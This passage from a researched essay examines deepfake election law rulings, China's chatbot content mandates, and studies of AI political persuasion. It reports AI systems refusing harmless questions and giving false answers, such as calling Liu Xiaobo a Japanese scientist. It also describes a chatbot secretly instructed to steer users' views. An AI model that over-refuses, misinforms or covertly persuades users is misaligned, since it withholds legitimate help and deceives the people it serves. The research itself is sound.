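The ban's length is harder to justify under the UN's three-part test. South Korea already uses labels, a milder measure, for the rest of the year, so it would have to show that labels stop working 90 days before a vote. The best argument for the ban is that nobody can correct a fake that appears on the last evening. That would justify a ban of several days, like Brazil's blackout around voting day, but not one of three months.

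### What American judges found

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California heard the challenges to both California laws. The plaintiffs against AB 2839 included Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan, and the satirical website the Babylon Bee. The court struck down AB 2839 on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

California had presented AB 2839 as a rule about authenticity, but the judge found that it favored some viewpoints over others. It punished deepfakes that were likely to harm a candidate or that undermined confidence in an election result, but not those that flattered a candidate or raised confidence in the result. The law also treated speakers differently, because with a disclaimer, candidates could post deepfakes of themselves and broadcasters could air deceptive material. The judge therefore applied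 strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

California passed the first half of the test. Mendez accepted that deepfakes can mislead voters and keep them from the polls, citing the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. But he thought the state could have written a narrower law, covering only false statements about when, where and how to vote, or speech that actually intimidated voters or interfered with voting. It could also have let only the harmed candidates sue, instead of every recipient. He also held that the law was too vague.

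The judge was less convincing on fact-checking. California's expert said that falsehoods of this kind spread too fast for governments to counter. The judge preferred the plaintiffs' expert, who pointed to X's user-written Community Notes and to Grok, which posted its denial of the Auschwitz gas chambers that November.

Other states have also lost when a judge has reached the constitutional question. At the end of January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law in another suit by the Babylon Bee, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's law, which applied for 60 days before an election, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The mailers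 in that case showed three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) reports.

Minnesota's law survives because no court has decided whether it is constitutional. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged it. In February 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit held that Kohls could not sue, because he labelled his videos as parody and so the law did not cover them. Franson could sue, but she had waited more than sixteen months to ask for an injunction against a law she had voted for. The court declined to give "guidance" on the constitutional question.

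The court later refused a rehearing, and the district court is holding the case for possible coordination with a suit by X, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page that Kohls's lawyers keep updated. A judge has rejected X's argument that federal law on platforms' liability overrides the state law, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. In December 2025 she denied X an early victory because it had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Weld's *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (2025). The state has since asked her to dismiss X's amended suit for the same reason, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

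California appealed, and the briefs filed in early 2026 concern AB 2655, the law on platforms. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled.

### The problem of satire

The video behind both of Kohls's suits shows why satire is hard to exempt. In July 2024 he published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labeled it as parody and disclosed that the sound or pictures were edited or digitally generated. Elon Musk then shared it on X without either disclosure, and Franson shared Musk's post.

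Minnesota's lawyers argued that no reasonable person would take the video for a real recording. The appeal judges disagreed, noting evidence that a sitting governor and a US senator had thought it realistic. California's lawyers told Mendez early in the case that a voter might believe the video, but later argued that the law did not reach satire because satire does not claim to be authentic.

A good parody imitates its target closely, so some viewers can take a clip as real when others see an obvious joke. The Montana mailers are a harder case because a photograph of a candidate holding a flag is plausible.

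California allowed satirists to publish deepfakes if they labelled the material as manipulated for satire or parody, in lettering of a prescribed size. On many videos that label would have filled the whole screen, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". Park used the same phrase about Hawaii's law. They were right about a label that covers the picture, but Kohls had labelled his own video, so a smaller label evidently need not ruin the joke. Park and Mendez also objected to the compulsion itself, because the state would be deciding how a comedian presents a joke.

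Labels are less useful when content can be copied without them. Musk's post of Kohls's video lacked the original label, and far more people may have seen that version. The machine-readable marks that the EU requires might work better if platforms preserve them and display a notice wherever the file appears.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of these laws think the courts are judging the rule by its worst-drafted version. California chose to favour flattering fakes, but Minnesota did not. Minnesota's law covers any intent to influence the result, so it prohibits a deepfake that invents a heroic rescue by a candidate as well as one that invents a bribe. The Eighth Circuit also reads that law as exempting labelled parody. South Korea's ban, too, applies regardless of whom the material helps.

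Supporters of regulating deception add that the law has always punished some kinds of impersonation. The *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), filed by a digital-rights group, defends AB 2839 and compares it with laws against posing as an official or using someone's likeness, although it concedes that AB 2839 goes further. A voice clone that gives voters the wrong election date harms them in the same way as a false notice on a polling station. A law limited to such cases would probably survive in the United States, because Judge Mendez suggested one.

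Requiring campaigns to disclose their use of AI is also easier to defend than requiring every comedian to do so. When Mendez first blocked AB 2839 in October 2024, a separate California rule requiring campaign advertisements to disclose their use of AI stayed in force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Campaigns already have to report their finances, so a line about AI adds little to their burden.

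A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Fortune (2024) that satire "remains alive and well in California". The EU has a better answer in Article 50 of its AI Act, which requires the makers of evidently satirical, artistic or fictional works to disclose a deepfake only in a way that does not hamper the audience's enjoyment. Someone still has to decide what is evidently satirical, but a wrong decision leads to a dispute over where to put a label, and the work can stay up in the meantime.

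These replies answer the charge of bias fairly well, but they are weaker against Mendez's point about compulsion, which applies to neutral labels too. American courts are also likely to keep striking down any rule that covers ordinary citizens' political jokes.

### Labelled advocacy

Suppose a group runs AI agents that post ten thousand messages a day urging voters to abolish elections. The group labels each message as AI-written, publishes its name, address and spending, and does not imitate real people. It has complied with every rule described here, including South Korea's, which bans realistic synthetic recordings and pictures but not plain argument.

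Many supporters of these rules would accept that. They hold that voters who know who is speaking, and how, should judge the message for themselves. In the United States, *Brandenburg* would also protect a person who posted it. Militant democrats will be less satisfied, because the movements Loewenstein described operated openly, as did the NPD.

Disclosure would still help the militant democrat in one way. A court cannot summon anyone from an anonymous swarm, but a group that has to publish its name and spending becomes an organisation, which German law allows the state to investigate and, on sufficient evidence, ban. Legislators could also limit bulk automation for every party, as the Venice Commission accepts for some paid advertising, reducing ten thousand messages to a few. To stop those few as well, a state would have to forbid what they advocate, and its officials would again have to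 decide which opinions are too dangerous to publish.

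## The case governments make for mandating political content in AI systems

Chinese officials decide what political content is acceptable before a chatbot reaches the public. To offer one in mainland China, a company must show that the chatbot will not produce certain political content but will still answer ordinary questions about the country. This is a content mandate, a state rule that requires AI output to conform to an official political line. The government presents its rules as lawful protection for the public and for a constitutional order that it describes as democratic.

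### Security, stability and sovereignty

China's main rules on chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Their stated aims are to promote the healthy development of the technology, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. A European law could list the same aims, but the Chinese rules differ, partly because Chinese officials mean something different by security.

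The Chinese government's white paper on national security (2025) calls it "the cornerstone" of progress in Chinese modernisation. President Xi Jinping first set out the paper's concept of national security, which extends to AI, cyberspace and public health. The people's security is the final aim, but the current-affairs magazine The Diplomat (2025) explains that the fundamental task is "political security", which means upholding the Communist Party's absolute leadership and the socialist system. In a translation by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, the white paper makes political security the "root" of the whole concept. On this view the party's rule keeps people safe, so speech that weakens the party endangers the public even if it causes no riots. The white paper also opposes "overstretching" the concept of national security, though in a passage about relations between countries.

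Stability is the more practical argument. The Interim Measures forbid content that undermines "social stability" and require extra checks on any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. They also make the provider responsible as a producer of online content, so Chinese regulators can hold the company responsible without settling whether a chatbot's answers are anyone's speech, which American scholars still dispute.

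The argument from sovereignty is that each state should govern the information that circulates within its territory. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, lists "cyberspace sovereignty" among the things it protects. The Interim Measures apply this idea to foreign chatbots by letting the internet regulator have them blocked if they break Chinese rules. The argument has some appeal outside China, because a country that imports its chatbots also imports their makers' decisions about what to refuse. Helberger and colleagues also want states to depend less on a few suppliers. However, sovereignty in this sense is a claim against foreign companies and governments. It can justify building a domestic chatbot, but it doesn't show that the state should decide what that chatbot tells citizens about politics.

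### China's own account of democracy

The Chinese government also claims to be defending democracy. The State Council Information Office's 2021 white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*, calls democracy a common value of humanity and describes a "whole-process people's democracy" under the party's leadership. Its main institution is the system of people's congresses, assemblies that represent the people at each level. According to China Daily, a state newspaper, the white paper says that China upholds "the unity of democracy and dictatorship", and that the two seem contradictory but together keep the people masters of the country.

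The Chinese government replies to foreign critics that a country's own people should judge whether it is democratic. According to the National People's Congress's *China issues white paper on its democracy* (2021), democracy has no fixed model, and judging every political system by a single standard is itself undemocratic. If this is accepted, forbidding a chatbot to call for the overthrow of the system looks much like militant democracy, since the state is protecting popular rule from people who would end it.

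The reply to foreign critics is partly fair, since outsiders have no vote in China. But it also creates a difficulty for the mandate, because people need to hear the case against their system to judge it, and the rules forbid chatbots from making part of that case.

A defender of the mandate could use the militant democrat's point about the power of AI companies, and add that an accountable government is better placed than a company to make these decisions. That argument depends on whether citizens can replace the government when it decides badly.

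### What a provider must do before launch

Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires everyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". These are twelve values that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, which include patriotism and harmony but also democracy, freedom and the rule of law. The article also forbids content such as inciting the overturn of the socialist system, harming the nation's image, inciting separatism, promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, and spreading "fake and harmful information". Article 5 encourages content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting", but only the prohibitions come with penalties.

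The rules took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a university or company that develops a model without offering it to the public.

A service that can shape opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithm with the regulators. After launch, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model to correct it and report the matter. If users do something illegal with the service, the provider must act against them, keep the records and report it. Officials can ask where the training data came from and how workers labelled it. A provider that breaks the rules may receive a warning or an order to correct the fault or suspend the service, and in serious cases faces prosecution.

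The filing system has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the internet regulator, reports that 1,245 services had completed filing by the end of October 2026, including 133 in the previous two months. Another 955 applications, which use models that others have already filed, had completed a simpler registration with local offices. Each application must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that developers can now submit compliance declarations to Apple for generative AI apps they distribute on the mainland.

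*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes this as delegated enforcement. Companies do the censoring, and the regulator checks them and can fine them or shut them down, as it already did with social media. According to a regulator's report cited in the paper, during a campaign from April to July 2025 the AI company Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and the security firm 360 made its filter more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

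### The national standard

The Interim Measures do not specify how a company can show that its chatbot complies. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, sets numerical criteria for compliance. Its drafters include Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

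The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of core socialist values and closely follow Article 4 of the Measures, ranging from inciting the subversion of state power to spreading false and harmful information. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex or health. The rest cover commercial violations such as infringing copyright, violations of personal rights such as defamation and breach of privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. European regulators would recognize most of these last categories.

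Control starts with the training data. Before collecting from a website or dataset, a provider must sample it and exclude it if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, the provider must sample the data again and then filter everything that remains. A provider that uses foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard gives no ratio.

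The provider then tests the finished system. The standard's reference methods call for:

- A keyword list of at least 10,000 entries, which the provider updates at least once a week. It needs at least 200 entries for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums add up to only 2,500, so the company decides where most of the list goes.
- A bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of every listed risk.
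- A bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. In a sample of 300 or more, it must refuse at least 95 per cent.
- A bank of at least 500 harmless questions that it should answer. In a sample of the same size, it may refuse at most 5 per cent.

The last requirement limits over-blocking. The main text of the standard tells providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and to answer all others. A chatbot that refused 16 harmless questions out of 300 would fail. None of the Western rules on deepfakes, platforms or elections that militant democrats have relied on includes such a numerical limit, which would be useful to borrow.

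In China the cap on refusals also strengthens the mandate. The harmless questions have to cover China's political system, its beliefs, its image, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a general chatbot cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether. Its answers must not harm the national image or contain any of the other listed risks. Under the standard, providers should also bring answers closer to "mainstream perception". A chatbot that refused these questions or answered them critically would fail, which leaves the official view or something close to it. How well the cap protects users depends on which harmless questions the company chooses, and a company that is unsure about a topic can put it in the bank of questions to refuse.

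It is unclear how strictly the authorities apply all this. The letters GB/T in the standard's number mark it as recommended, and its list of risks and its test methods are in appendices labelled "for reference". But the 90 per cent threshold is in the main text, and according to its introduction the document supports filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble getting approval. The Georgetown University centre that published the English translation doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

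### Rules added in 2026

In April 2026 five government bodies issued rules on "human-like interaction services", meaning AI companions and similar products that offer continuing emotional contact. The rules took effect on 15 July. The law firm Han Kun (2026) describes them as part of a rapid series that also included measures on ethics reviews and draft rules on digital humans. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, had described the draft of the April rules as moving well beyond the earlier focus on content control to address addiction and psychological harm.

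Much of the final text supports that description. Providers must not offer minors virtual partners, and they must remind anyone who shows signs of addiction how long they have been talking to a machine. But the rules also tighten political control. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a note by the international law firm Latham & Watkins, lists "historical nihilism" among the forbidden content. The party uses this term for accounts of the past that undermine its own, and the 2023 list did not include it. Training data must now also comply with core socialist values, whereas the 2023 Measures called for lawful sources and for truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity.

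Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered or 100,000 monthly users. Serious violations bring fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about 1,500 to 15,000 dollars), and up to twice that if someone's life or health suffers. These fines matter less to a large company than losing permission to operate. The rules exclude services for general questions, work and study, so the 2023 Measures still govern an ordinary chatbot's answers about history.

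Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) gives the regulations' aims in almost the same words as the 2023 Measures, with national security and the public interest ahead of individual rights. Officials treat protecting a lonely teenager from a manipulative AI companion as part of the same task as protecting the state from subversion.

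### What Chinese models refuse

Pan, of Stanford, and Xu, of Princeton, compared four models developed in China (Baichuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) with five American ones (two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and three of OpenAI's GPT models). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to each model in 100 separate conversations, changing the order of the questions each time. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually.

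| Model, with questions in Chinese | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|
| Baichuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| The five American models | 0 to 2.8% |

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when the researchers left out the refusals. In one case, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

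Pan and Xu also measured how often an answer was completely inaccurate, meaning that it left out the key facts. This evidence is weaker because, although DeepSeek gave such answers in about 22 per cent of cases, Baichuan and ChatGLM did so in 8 per cent, which is within the American models' range of 6 to 10. One Chinese model, when asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who called for an end to one-party rule and died in custody, described him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Users who get a refusal can at least tell that something is missing, but someone who has never heard of Liu has no reason to doubt this answer.

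These rates do not describe everyday use, because the researchers chose most of the questions for their sensitivity. The gap between the two groups was much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions on topics that the censored search engine Baidu does cover. This is consistent with the companies restricting particular subjects, and makes it unlikely that the Chinese models were simply worse or that their makers had fewer resources.

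### What the comparison cannot separate

A Chinese model might refuse a question because its developer trained it to, or because a filter stopped the answer. It might answer badly because its training text had already been censored. Pan and Xu point out that decades of control have removed most material about protests from the Chinese internet, and that government positions are common in the data developers use worldwide.

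They tried to isolate the effect of training data by asking the same questions in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, which suggests that Chinese text has some effect. But the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models, so training data alone probably does not explain the result. The test is imperfect because a model carries what it learns from Chinese text into its English answers.

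Other studies suggest that a government that controls its own press can influence foreign chatbots through their training data, without giving their makers any orders. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* whose researchers identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset that developers use to train language models, and examined the influence of China's media on political subjects. The findings suggest that Chinese information control affects models built elsewhere, although they do not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated any American company's system. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it tested, using a classifier that was 91 per cent accurate at recognising sanitised Chinese text.

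Outright refusal is harder to attribute to the data, because the American models almost never refused. The earlier study that sorted requests by their potential to mobilise people suggests the same, since the Chinese models it tested could recognise harmless criticism but still declined to write it. However, it is unclear from a refusal alone whether a regulator required it or a cautious company went further than it had to.

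ChatGLM refused least of the four Chinese models, and Pan and Xu tested a version released before the Interim Measures took effect. That fits the view that regulation caused the refusals, but it is only one model, and its university origins may also explain the difference. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish cause. It also can't measure the effect of the current standard, because they submitted the paper months before the standard took effect. They wrote the questions in June 2023 and tested only one of the four Chinese models in 2025. They questioned the models directly rather than through consumer apps, where they saw whole conversations disappear after a sensitive question. Ordinary users may therefore meet more censorship than the table shows.

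### Russia

Russia's constitution seems to rule out a mandate like China's, since Article 13 forbids any compulsory state ideology and Article 29 forbids censorship. The state still promotes official values. A presidential decree of November 2022 lists "traditional" Russian values, including patriotism, strong families and historical memory, and treats protecting them as a matter of national security. A year later, at an AI conference in Moscow, Vladimir Putin complained that Western search engines and generative models leave out or erase Russian culture, and called foreign dominance of the field unacceptable. This is also an argument from sovereignty, but it appeals to culture rather than the party. Companies that offer chatbots in Russia must obey its general speech laws too, including those on extremism.

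### Vietnam

Vietnam is closer to China, because its constitution also gives the Communist Party the leading role. Article 14 allows the state to limit rights only by law and only where necessary for purposes such as national security, social order and public morality, in wording close to that of the three-part test. The 2018 Cybersecurity Law forbids people to use the internet to distort history or deny the achievements of the revolution. A general AI law followed in December 2025 and took effect in March 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it sorts systems by risk, and among other things it prohibits fabricated content that could seriously endanger national security or social order. Vietnam's political limits on chatbots thus come largely from its older speech laws, and its AI law looks much like those of democracies.

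### The same words

All three governments act through published law and appeal to public order, as a Turkish court did when it restricted some of Grok's answers in July 2025. Article 35 of China's constitution promises freedom of speech, and Article 1 forbids anyone to disrupt the socialist system. Germany's Basic Law has a similar pairing. Chinese officials describe their controls on AI as the rule of law. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026), an English translation of an article by Professor Zou Zugeng in the party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, is one example.

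China's list of forbidden content also overlaps with the criminal law of many democracies, which bans incitement to ethnic hatred, support for terrorism and calls to overthrow the state by force. Beijing defends its limits on AI in the same terms a militant democrat might use, saying that they have a basis in law, protect the constitution and target extremism. Precision does not distinguish democratic limits from Chinese ones either, since the Chinese standard contains more exact thresholds than any German statute on political speech.

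Some items on the Chinese list would fail the UN Human Rights Committee's test. A ban on "harming the nation's image" serves no permitted aim and is too vague. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so the Covenant does not legally bind China. Russia and Vietnam are both parties to it.

The larger difference is what each constitution puts beyond challenge. A German party may campaign to change much of the constitution and to remove the government at every election. In China the protected core includes the leadership of one party, so a peaceful proposal for competitive elections can count as an attack on the system. A Chinese official could answer that the core of every constitution is a choice, as the German judges admit about their own.

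## How much danger AI-generated political speech poses, and whether bans reduce it

China's regulators can forbid a chatbot's answer without showing that it endangers anyone, but German judges can ban a party only if its attack on the democratic order could succeed. A militant democrat who wants to apply the German model to AI therefore has to show a danger. Supporters and critics of limits disagree about how large that danger is and whether a ban would reduce it.

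### What would count as a weighty sign

An AI system has no money, seats or allies for judges to weigh, so they would have to look for signs of potentiality in the people who use it and the effect they have. A fluent speech praising dictatorship would not be enough, just as the NPD's brochures were not. Better evidence would be an organised group or company that uses AI to campaign against democratic government, reaches a large share of voters, and changes their behaviour for long enough to matter at an election.

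Threats would also count, even if they persuaded nobody. An operator whose AI agents threatened every candidate and journalist in a district could create the regional "atmosphere of fear" that the German judges had in mind.

No court appears to have considered such a case. But researchers have measured how far a conversation with an AI system can change someone's political views, which is one part of the case.

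### How far a conversation moves people

In the largest experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. Compared with a control group, the most advanced models shifted their ratings by roughly 9 to 12 points. Conversations with two of these models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

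The researchers also tested what makes a model persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with only about 1.6 more points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial training. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which is somewhat reassuring about the personalised campaigns that worry Helberger and colleagues. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive.

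The researchers then built a second model that predicted which of a dozen or more draft replies would change the listener's mind. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, as high as that of one of the GPT-4o versions. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so an extremist group could use one without any company's permission.

Where these techniques made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that the models work by "providing many factual claims that support their side", and that even accurate claims can mislead by omission. The models persuade with what looks like reasoned argument, not the emotional technique Loewenstein described. Democrats can use such argument as easily as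 their opponents can.

Voters are harder to move on candidates they already know. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments around three national elections. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. These effects were larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements, and about a third remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is unclear whether the results would hold in a real campaign.

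By 2026, AI models were more persuasive than trained people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points and the canvassers by 6.9, while the AI systems averaged about 14 in the first two studies. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that did better than them, did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

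The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong.

When the same researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. An operator who wanted to change an election result would therefore have to reach people shortly before the vote or keep talking to them.

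Militant democrats may find the results on political action more troubling. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real causes, from nuclear disarmament to democratic reform. Participants who talked to a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address in one experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the other. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. A movement that wants to mobilise its existing followers, like the fascists Loewenstein described, might therefore gain more from AI than one that needs converts. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the experiments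 do not show that a chatbot could bring the same people to a violent rally.

Companies had not blocked political persuasion in their standard models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to argue for immigration or against the minimum wage, and all of them did so in every conversation. Those are ordinary opinions, so refusing would have been over-blocking. The experiments described here concerned policies, candidates and charities, and someone who changes their mind about the minimum wage may not change it about whether to hold elections.

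### Why an effect in a survey is not an effect on votes

An average shift of 10 points on a scale of agreement doesn't mean that 10% of voters change sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees and someone who moves from 60 to 70 already agreed. The average also covers only people whom researchers paid to have the conversation. If one voter in twenty had such a conversation about a candidate and each moved 10 points, the average shift across the electorate would be half a point, falling to about a fifth of a point a month later. A rival campaign with the same tools would cancel some of that.

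*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compares covert and open persuasion by chatbots. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited 3,160 voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to spend the next eight weeks arguing against some participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

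The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure based on how widely people's answers are spread. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

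The hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants had heard the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics of conversation, but 40 per cent still never heard it mentioned. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument.

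This is the best evidence against the fear that a company could quietly steer a nation's opinions, but it covers only one issue over eight weeks. The researchers chose basic income because few people hold firm views on it, so the effect on support for a familiar party would probably be smaller. The experiment did not test automated accounts that start conversations themselves and so can create their own opportunities to persuade people. A shift of one point can also decide an election. Karol Nawrocki won Poland's presidency in 2025 with 50.89 per cent of the vote, so he would have lost if one voter in a hundred had switched from him to his opponent. Small effects therefore matter, but changing the winner of a close race does not abolish democracy.

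### What people have counted in real elections

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Zürich, compiled a database of 215 incidents of generative AI use in 2024 national elections. Its report, *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), covers 50 countries and uses ranging from fake audio and video to voter targeting. According to IPIE's press release, the incidents were drawn from global media coverage, so the count depends on what journalists noticed and would miss private conversations almost entirely. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *The Generative AI Factor at the Ballot Box* (2024) is a similar catalogue for the 2024 European Parliament elections.

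A list of incidents shows that campaigns are using the technology, but not how many votes it changed. Simon and Altay (2025) review the evidence on 2024 in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and argue that the large effects many people predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Romania's annulled election does not contradict them, because the judges did not estimate any effect on votes or identify any AI-generated material.

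The American midterms of 2026 produced much better figures on spending. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 advertisements made at least partly with AI. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported 164 by early September, with just under 80 million dollars spent on them. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reported that the count reached 220 advertisements and 137 million dollars in October. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that more than 70 per cent of the videos did not disclose the use of AI. The researchers call their figures an undercount because they found the advertisements through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing.

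The final figure for spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms was 187 million dollars, more than 3,000 times the amount in 2024, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, who cites the journalism institute Poynter. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put all advertising for the cycle at more than 7 billion dollars by late October, so AI-generated advertisements accounted for less than 3 per cent of spending.

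Groups affiliated with the Republicans placed 90 per cent of the AI-made advertisements, and the party then lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, cites Republican strategists who said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Texas Senate race. But an unpopular party can lose even if its advertisements help it, and campaigns spend most where races are close, so these results cannot show what effect AI had. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the material. No published study appears to have measured an effect of AI-generated speech on any real election result.

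Some harms would not show up in a vote count. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry voters will start to doubt genuine recordings as well as fall for fakes. If so, a politician could dismiss real evidence of wrongdoing as AI-generated. This risk supports marking authentic material more than it supports banning anti-democratic opinions.

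On present evidence, AI speech by itself falls far short of the German standard. The case would change if a party with the AfD's seats and money also ran persuasive agents on a large scale, but most of the evidence would then be the party's strength.

### What Weimar shows about prosecution

Opponents of speech bans often point out that Weimar Germany had them and enforced them. The Canadian civil-liberties lawyer Alan Borovoy wrote in *When Freedoms Collide* (1988) that there were more than 200 prosecutions for antisemitic speech in the fifteen years before Hitler took power, and that the leading Jewish organisation thought the authorities had mishandled no more than a tenth of them. Courts convicted Julius Streicher, who published the antisemitic weekly *Der Stürmer*, several times and sent him to prison.

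The authorities also banned the Nazi party after Hitler's failed coup of November 1923, and it remained illegal until early 1925. Bavaria then barred Hitler from speaking in public until 1927, and Prussia, the largest state, did so until 1928. The party used this as publicity, claiming on a poster that showed him with his mouth taped shut that he was the only man in the world not allowed to speak in Germany. In 1930 it won 18.3 per cent of the vote.

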